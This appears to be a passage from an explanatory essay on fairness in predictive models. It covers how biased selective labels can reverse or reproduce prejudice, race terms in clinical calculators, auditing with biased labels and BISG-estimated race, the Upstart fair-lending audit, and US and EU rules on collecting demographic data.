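Let μ be the share of women with a given file who would do good work. At the interview, the manager learns something that never enters the file, and U is how far this moves a particular woman's chance above or below μ. The manager hires a man if his chance is at least K, but hires a woman only if hers is at least K + τ, where τ measures the prejudice. A model trained on past hires then learns this rate for women:

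E[Y | file, woman, hired] = μ + E[U | U ≥ K + τ − μ]

The last term is the average interview impression among the women who cleared the bar. Raising τ removes the weakest of them, so the average rises or stays the same. The men's formula doesn't contain τ, so the more prejudiced the manager is, the higher the model rates women, while its ratings of men don't change. Rambachan and Roth prove that, under certain conditions, this still holds when the manager makes random errors of judgement.

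Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply with identical files. Of each sex, a third make a weak impression and have a 30% chance of doing good work, a third make a middling impression and have a 60% chance, and a third make a strong impression and have a 90% chance. The manager hires men with at least a 50% chance and women with at least an 80% chance. Two thirds of the men get jobs, and 75% of them do good work. Only the third of women who make a strong impression get jobs, and 90% of them do good work.

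| What the model learns to predict | Aware model, men | Aware model, women | Blind model, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work, using only the people hired | 75% | 90% | 80% |
| Whether the manager hired the person | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| Good work, counting everyone rejected as a failure | 50% | 30% | 40% |

The true rate is 60% for both sexes. An aware model reverses the manager's prejudice only if it is trained on the first label, and reproduces it if trained on either of the others. This is because in the first row the prejudice affects which people are in the data, while in the other two it affects the label itself.

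Labels that inherit prejudice are common. Rambachan and Roth cite several papers in which developers automate hiring by predicting past hiring decisions. In medicine, developers often count a patient as healthy if nobody has tested them. A diabetes diagnosis, for example, is positive only for people who are ill and whom a doctor has examined. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) proposes estimating the missing results instead of treating them as negative. On synthetic data and hospital records of sepsis, this method narrowed the performance gap between groups without making the model worse at ranking patients.

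Bias reversal is good for women who apply, but it doesn't make the predictions accurate. In the first row, the aware model overrates men by 15 points and women by 30, while the blind model overrates everyone by 20. The mean squared error is 0.056 for the aware model and 0.040 for the blind one. If the two groups are really alike, the blind model in this setting is never less accurate than the aware one. The group that faces the lower bar supplies more of the records, and those records exaggerate its ability less, so the blind model's average is closer to the more accurate estimate. A firm that keeps sex in the model for bias reversal is therefore giving up some accuracy to compensate women for past treatment, which it may have good reason to do.

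A firm can't calculate these errors from its own records because no one observes how rejected applicants would have performed on the job. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies how much we can still learn from such incomplete data about the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

A manager who holds women to a lower hiring standard has the opposite effect. The women hired do worse on average than the men, and a model trained on those results learns to rate women lower. A programme meant to help a group can therefore lower the scores a model gives its members.

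### The police searches and the role of race as an input

Rambachan and Roth developed their argument for police searches, where prejudice means searching Black pedestrians on weaker evidence. These searches find contraband less often than they would if officers were unprejudiced, so a model trained on search data rates Black pedestrians as less risky. If officers searched every Black pedestrian, the model's predictions for them would be right, but its predictions for White pedestrians would still be too high.

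Dropping race makes the result less predictable. If race can be inferred perfectly from the other inputs, the blind model makes the same predictions as the aware one and reverses the prejudice just as much. The proxies then restore an advantage for Black pedestrians, rather than the disadvantage proxies usually restore. If race can be inferred only partly, the effect can go either way. Suppose nearly all White pedestrians and very few Black pedestrians have some feature on file, and the extra Black pedestrians whom prejudiced officers search are among those few. Searches of these pedestrians mostly find nothing, which lowers the predicted risk of everyone with the feature, nearly all of whom are White.

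Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police made more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They used half of the searches of Black and White pedestrians to train a model to predict who was carrying contraband. The model's inputs included the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as a suspicious object, which stood in for information that a later developer would not have.

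In the other half, they erased the results of searches with a low predicted chance of success, as though those searches had never happened. They always erased half the searches but varied the threshold for each race, so that Black pedestrians made up between 80% and 95% of the remaining searches. They then trained new models without the officers' reasons. As the simulated prejudice increased, a model that predicted contraband among the people searched put fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half. Models that predicted the search itself, or that counted everyone not searched as carrying nothing, put more of them there.

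This confirms that the effect can occur with real inputs and an ordinary logistic regression. It doesn't show that real police data have reversed officers' prejudice, because the researchers created the prejudice themselves, in exactly the form the theory assumes. Everyone in the data had already been searched by real officers, who may have had prejudices of their own. All the models used race, so the exercise doesn't test the effect of dropping it.

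### Changing the decision instead of the prediction

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that blinding a model to race is a mistake in general. In their view, a preference for fairness should change how someone uses a prediction, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group, but not the prediction itself. In their college admissions example, including race can increase both equity and efficiency.

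A college that uses an aware model can admit more disadvantaged students and stronger students at the same time if, for example, a test score predicts college grades less well in one group than in another. A blind model has to give the score the same weight for everyone, so it ranks applicants poorly within both groups, as the blind cancer model did with family history. With an aware model, the college can rank each group properly and then decide how many students to take from each.

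Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, prove a version of the claim that allows for biased labels. Their decision-maker has a fixed number of places and gives extra weight to good outcomes in the disadvantaged group. With enough data, the best method is to train the most accurate model of the recorded label, using group membership and every other useful input. The decision-maker then uses prior beliefs about how the records are wrong to convert the model's predictions into predictions of the true outcome, and sets a separate cut-off for each group. The preference for equity affects only the cut-offs. The decision-maker should ignore the records only if it thinks they contain no information about the true outcome.

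Kleinberg and colleagues are right that the aware model is the better starting point, but only for someone who knows roughly how to correct its predictions. In the earlier two-group example, a firm could correct them exactly if it knew how far its supervisors underrated the second group. Without any correction, the aware model's predictions had twice the blind model's error.

A partial correction can be enough to justify keeping the characteristic. In the earlier case, the true rates were 60% and 55%, the recorded rates were 60% and 40%, and a firm that made no correction should drop the characteristic. If the firm can establish that bias accounts for at least 12 points of the 20-point recorded difference, it can raise the second group's figure to 52%. The remaining difference is 8 points, which is less than twice the true difference of 5, so the firm should keep the characteristic. The twofold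 rule applies to the difference that remains after the firm has corrected the records as well as it can.

The law may prevent a firm from correcting predictions even when it knows how. American employers may not use different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests, and adding points to one group's scores has the same effect. Where the law rules out any later adjustment, the firm must choose between a model that uses the characteristic without correction and one that leaves it out, so the argument for separating the prediction from the decision no longer helps.

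Rambachan and colleagues also don't trust every firm with this freedom, because some employers are prejudiced and more inputs give them more ways to screen people out. They conclude that a regulator who can't inspect a firm's model may need to restrict its inputs, as discrimination law does now. If the firm has to disclose its data, training method and decision rule, the regulator can allow any characteristic that helps predict the outcome. In this part of the argument, they assume that people who match on their other characteristics are equally productive whatever their group, so it doesn't cover cases like diabetes, where the groups differ even after allowing for the other inputs.

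### Race terms and beliefs in innate difference

Many doctors object to race terms even when they improve predictions. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an internist describes finishing a careful half-hour visit and then having to answer a heart-risk calculator's question, "Black, White, or other?" The internist welcomes new guidelines that no longer require the answer. The American Heart Association has published equations for heart disease that leave race out, and hospitals have largely replaced the older kidney equations that included it.

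A calculator with a race term could lead doctors and patients to believe that races differ by nature. In *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health*, Were, Li and colleagues (2025) stress that race is a social category with no biological basis, and that developers should not use it as a proxy for genes. They would include race only if it makes a model fairer and the developers understand what it represents. They also recommend asking whether social information could replace it. They cite a study by Segar and others in which adding data such as income, education and location improved predictions of which Black patients would die in hospital.

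Replacing race with such facts is better when it works, but income and insurance did not fix the blind diabetes model. Were and colleagues accept that simply discarding race can do greater harm. They also point out that American administrative databases record race wrongly more often for patients who aren't White. This weakens the case for keeping race, since an aware model would apply the wrong adjustment to some of the people it is supposed to help.

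A race term can be useful without reflecting anything innate. In the family-history example, it helped only because doctors had kept worse records for one group. But a doctor who sees a box marked "race" can't tell whether it corrects for poor records, unequal living conditions or a biological difference, and may assume it reflects biology. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, who favour judging models by their results, acknowledge this danger. They also accept that someone could reasonably think it wrong to base a decision about a person on their race, whatever the benefits.

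Neither diabetes paper measures how a race term affects beliefs or trust, but their figures show that even a small effect could cancel the average gain from using race. About half of American adults have a diabetes risk of 6% or more. On the scale that Coots and colleagues use, someone with a 6% risk who refuses a test because the question about race offended them loses about $320. If one in 40 Asian patients with that risk refused, the loss would cancel the average gain of $7.77. For Black patients, whose average gain is 4 cents, one refusal in 8,000 would be enough. When a hospital has to ration treatment, the gain from using race is much larger, so it would take far more lost trust to outweigh it.

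## Disparities that go unseen when the characteristic is not recorded

A hospital that stops asking patients about race may avoid offending some of them, but it can no longer check whether its risk scores work equally well for every racial group. A firm that only leaves a characteristic out of its model can still keep it in a separate file for auditors. Deleting that file, or never collecting the data, doesn't change how a hiring model that doesn't use sex as an input treats women, but it prevents anyone from measuring how the model's treatment of women compares with its treatment of men.

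The firm in the earlier interview example overlooks 15 of the 50 good men and 30 of the 50 good women. If it didn't record sex, it would see only that it had overlooked 45% of the good candidates, even if it somehow learned how every applicant would have performed.

### What each check can miss

All the usual checks need to know who belongs to which group, and most need more than that.

| Check | What the auditor needs | What it can miss |
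|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | Group and decision | Careless choices within a group, if the totals come out equal |
| Error rates | Group, decision and outcome, including outcomes for rejected people | Errors that the labels share |
| Calibration | Group, score and outcome | A score that ignores useful facts about individuals |

Outcome data is often the hardest requirement to meet. A lender can compare approval rates for all applicants, but it can check calibration only among the people it approved, because it doesn't observe whether the others would have repaid. This is known as the selective labels problem. These checks can also miss a problem that affects only older women, for example, if the lender compares only men with women.

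### Auditing against biased labels

Biased labels can't distort selection rates, but they can make a model look fair on the other two checks when it isn't. Suppose 60 of the 100 people in each group would do good work, but supervisors give good ratings to all 60 in the first group and only 40 of those 60 in the second. A model that selects exactly the people with good ratings makes no mistakes when checked against the ratings, but it overlooks a third of the second group's good workers and none of the first's. The hospital algorithm described earlier would have passed a similar test that compared its predictions with actual spending.

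The measured gap can even shrink while the true gap grows. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained networks to trace outlines in photographs of faces. They shrank the outlines in some of the women's training labels and left the men's unchanged, so they had both the correct and the biased labels. They scored each network by overlap, the area its outline shares with the labelled one as a percentage of the area the two cover together. The gap is the men's score minus the women's.

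| Share of women's outlines that the researchers shrank | Gap against the biased labels | Gap against the correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

An auditor who had only the biased labels would think the second network slightly fairer than the first, although its true gap was three times as large. This is probably because a network trained on labels that are half correct still draws many of the women's outlines at nearly full size, so they don't match the shrunken labels. Once most of the labels are wrong, the network learns to shrink the outlines too, so they match. An audit that uses biased labels can also exaggerate the gap. When the researchers enlarged half of the women's outlines instead, the measured gap was 8.3 points and the true gap was 1.7.

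Training the network to equalise its results on the biased labels barely changed the true gap, which stayed between 5.6 and 5.8 points when half of the women's outlines were wrong. A different network learned the labelling style for each sex separately and then treated every photograph as a man's, which cut the gap to 0.5 points. This is the same method as entering every job applicant as a member of the fairly rated group. It requires knowing people's sex during training and knowing that the men's labels are correct.

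Parikh and colleagues also looked for bias without using the correct labels, by counting the places where a network's confident predictions differed from the labels it was given. As the share of shrunken outlines rose from zero to half, the suspected error rate rose from 3% to 15% for women and stayed at about 3% for men. The method worked less well when every woman's outline was wrong, because the network had learned the error. It also works only if the photographs can be sorted by sex.

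### Estimating race from a name and address

Most American lenders outside the mortgage market have no record of their applicants' race, so auditors estimate it. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines census figures on surnames with census figures on places. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula, which is an application of Bayes' rule:

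P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σᵣ′ P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′)

The left side is the probability that someone with surname s who lives in area g belongs to race r. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to that race, and P(g | r) is the share of people of that race who live in that area. The denominator adds up the same product for every race, so that the probabilities total 1.

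Suppose, to keep to two groups, that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White. An applicant with that surname lives in an area that is home to 6 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans. The probability that the applicant is Black is

(0.40 × 0.0006) / (0.40 × 0.0006 + 0.60 × 0.0001) = 0.80

If the same person lived in an area that is home to 1 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 3 in every 10,000 White Americans, the probability would be 18%.

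The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where people live. That isn't quite true, because relatives often share a surname and live near each other.

### How estimated race distorts a gap

Suppose a lender approves 80% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants in one area. Judging by their names, half of the applicants each have a 20% chance of being Black, and the other half each have an 80% chance. Within each race, approvals don't depend on the name, so the lender approves 76% of the first half and 64% of the second.

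An auditor could assign each person to their most likely race, or count each person partly in both groups, in proportion to their probability of belonging to each. Both methods understate the gap, because each estimated group contains members of the other.

| Method | White approval rate | Black approval rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual race | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Most likely race | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
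| Weighting by probability | 73.6% | 66.4% | 7.2 points |

Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, prove a general rule for assigning people to their most likely race. With two groups in a single place, and outcomes that don't depend on names once race is known,

measured gap = true gap × (1 − e₁ − e₀)

Here e₁ and e₀ are the shares of each estimated group that actually belong to the other group. Both are 20% in the example, so the auditor measures a gap 60% as large as the true one.

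In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) found losses of about this size among 19,998 real voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records the race people report. In their sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. Methods that assigned each voter a single race understated the gap by 36% to 65%, and weighting by probability understated it by 58% to 81%.

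Weighting does better at counting people. When Chasalow and colleagues assigned each Florida voter to one race, they overestimated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points. Averaging the voters' race probabilities instead underestimated it by 1.4 points. An auditor could therefore have a good estimate of how many Black applicants a lender has but a poor estimate of how the lender treats them.

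Estimating race can also exaggerate a gap when the data cover many places. Xin and colleagues matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters with car insurance prices for their zip code, age and sex. Using self-reported race, they found that Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than White voters. When they estimated race with a version of BISG that also uses first names, the gap was $3.42. This was larger even though the method labelled about a third of Black voters as White, and such mixing of groups alone would have reduced the gap to $1.71.

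The gap is larger with estimated race because the method tends to assign people to the predominant race of their area. White people in mostly Black zip codes are therefore more likely to be placed in the Black group, where their areas' prices are counted. This effect may be unusually strong here, because the prices are for one standard driver and differ between people of the same age and sex only by zip code. It remained after adjusting for age, sex, and local income, poverty and unemployment. The adjusted gap was $1.74 with reported race and $2.27 with estimated race.

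### Better estimates of the gap

The lending example also shows how an auditor could recover the true approval rates. As the chance of being Black rises from 20% to 80%, approvals fall by 12 points. Extending the line to 0% and 100% gives the correct approval rates of 80% and 60%. BIRDiE, a method that Cory McCartan and others developed, uses this kind of pattern in a fuller statistical model. Pipal and colleagues applied it to BISG probabilities to estimate the gap in Democratic registration, which was actually 52.9 points. The estimate was 54.1 points using county data, and within 3 points of the true gap using surnames alone or smaller areas.

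BIRDiE assumes that names don't affect outcomes among people of the same race in the same place. This is reasonable for a model that doesn't use names, though it could fail if, for example, surnames were related to income within a race. It would be a bad assumption if a loan officer turned away applicants because their names sounded Black. Some versions of BIRDiE that estimated separate rates for each county also understated the registration gap by as much as 12 points.

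BISG also needs a table of surnames by race, which few countries have. Chasalow and colleagues instead start from lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write, and use the geography of similar names to turn these lists into probabilities. On American voter files, BIRDiE gave nearly the same gaps with these probabilities as with BISG's. The researchers also tested the probabilities on religious groups in Lebanon and on Chinese and Japanese people in the 1900 American census.

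Asking a language model to name each person's race directly is less promising. In the North Carolina test, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of the voters and was right about 89% of those it labelled. It answered "Unknown" for many older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were unusually young. This was the main reason a true age gap of 4.3 years between White and Black voters appeared to be 10.3 years.

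### A lender whose model left out race

Upstart, the lending platform that funded Sharma's research on proxies, uses borrowers' education as well as their credit records to predict whether they will repay. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, objected that using education could disadvantage communities of colour. The three parties agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine the model, and the firm reported its findings in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021).

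The model's inputs included no protected characteristics, and no single input meaningfully predicted race. Relman Colfax couldn't rule out that the model combined several inputs into a proxy.

The investigators tested the model's outcomes on people who had applied in the first three months of 2021, treating them all as if they had asked for the same loan. They estimated race with BISG, weighting by probability, and sex from first names. They divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group and considered a disparity large enough to matter if the ratio was below 0.90. For example, if a lender approves 50% of White applicants and 44% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.88.

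Black applicants' approval ratio was below the 0.90 threshold. Women were approved less often than men, but their ratio did not fall below the threshold. Hispanic and Asian applicants did better than White applicants. According to Relman Colfax's third report (2022), the disparity for Black applicants persisted into 2022. The investigators identified an alternative model that would probably have reduced the disparity and still met Upstart's business needs. Upstart had updated its own model before they finished the analysis, so they recommended that Upstart repeat the search on the new model.

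Upstart accepted most of Relman Colfax's recommendations but not its standard for judging alternative models. Relman Colfax wanted to count a fairer model as good enough if its performance fell within the range of uncertainty around the existing model's. Upstart replied that this would make its models unacceptably less accurate. In its final report (2024), Relman Colfax warns that if an alternative has to match the existing model exactly, lenders may rarely or never adopt one.

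The audit found a disparity that no one could have seen from Upstart's list of inputs, but the size of the disparity is uncertain. Weighting by probability tends to understate gaps within a place and can overstate them across places. The test also did not control for credit history, so it doesn't show whether the model misjudged Black applicants' risk. Relman Colfax deliberately left out that control because ordinary credit criteria can cause a disparity that a different model would reduce.

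Other investigations have cleared the lender. In 2019 Goldman Sachs, which issued the Apple Card, was accused of giving women lower credit limits. Orrick (2021), a law firm, reports that New York's financial regulator reviewed data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no unlawful discrimination. The model used for the card also excluded the prohibited characteristics, so excluding them didn't show whether the lender had discriminated in either case.

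### What the law allows

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to use race or sex in a credit model, with limited exceptions. Relman Colfax explains that the ban extends to close proxies. An input usually counts as a close proxy if it predicts repayment only or mainly because it correlates with the characteristic. Regulation B, which implements the act, generally stops lenders from collecting applicants' race except for mortgages, where another law requires lenders to collect and report it.

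Employers have more freedom to collect demographic data. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the *California Law Review*, points out that American employers and governments routinely do so without legal difficulty, and argues that using the data to find and remove an unfair obstacle is not discrimination. Giving a model someone's race when it assesses them is riskier, and the article considers some such uses legally uncertain and others probably illegal. The article predates the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious college admissions, which may have made courts less receptive to its argument.

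Recent federal changes mostly concern what happens after an audit finds a gap. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases, which rest on the doctrine from *Griggs* that a practice can be illegal because of its effects alone. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing such cases in August 2026.

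The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also removed or narrowed three long-standing protections in Regulation B, which it writes. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced on October 29, on behalf of the plaintiffs' lawyers, that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association had sued over the change. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

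Federal support has also weakened for one of the exceptions, special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders design loans for underserved groups. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its 2020 advice on how to run them. *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (Volkova, 2026) describes seven agencies rescinding a 2022 statement that encouraged the programmes.

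These decisions don't repeal any statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue. In lending, the doctrine depends more on regulations and court rulings, which makes it more vulnerable. A lender now has less reason to fear a federal investigation, and so less reason to look for disparities.

European law generally forbids organisations to process data about race, religion, health or sexual orientation, though not sex or age, without a specific justification such as explicit consent. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act makes an exception for developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and lending. They may process such data when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice. They must restrict access to the data, not share it with other organisations, and delete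 it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI.

### The case against keeping records

The main objection to collecting such data is that somebody may misuse it. An employer that knows every applicant's race can discriminate more easily, and a thief or a hostile government can obtain the file. During the Second World War, the US Census Bureau gave the army neighbourhood counts of Japanese Americans, which helped the army force them from their homes. Applicants may also suspect that their answers will count against them, even if the employer promises otherwise.

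Refusing to collect race protects people less than it seems to, because a prejudiced lender can estimate race from names and addresses, just as an auditor does. An estimate too rough to measure a disparity may still be accurate enough for a lender to use in turning people away. But self-reported records are more accurate than estimates and can include characteristics that a name doesn't reveal, such as sexual orientation or disability, so keeping them does add a risk of discrimination.

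Xin and colleagues favour an arrangement that the British government has studied, in which a trusted third party holds the demographic data and runs the checks. An insurer would learn the size of a disparity without learning any customer's race. The arrangement offers little protection against a government that can compel the third party to hand over the data.

A firm could also ask only a sample of applicants about the characteristic and delete the answers after the audit. With approval rates near 50%, about 770 people from each group would be enough to measure a gap to within 5 points. But people can decline to answer, and missing answers can distort a measured gap as badly as wrong ones, as they did when Claude Haiku left half of the voters unlabelled. If the applicants who most distrust a lender are also the ones it treats worst, a voluntary survey will make the lender look fairer than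 it is.
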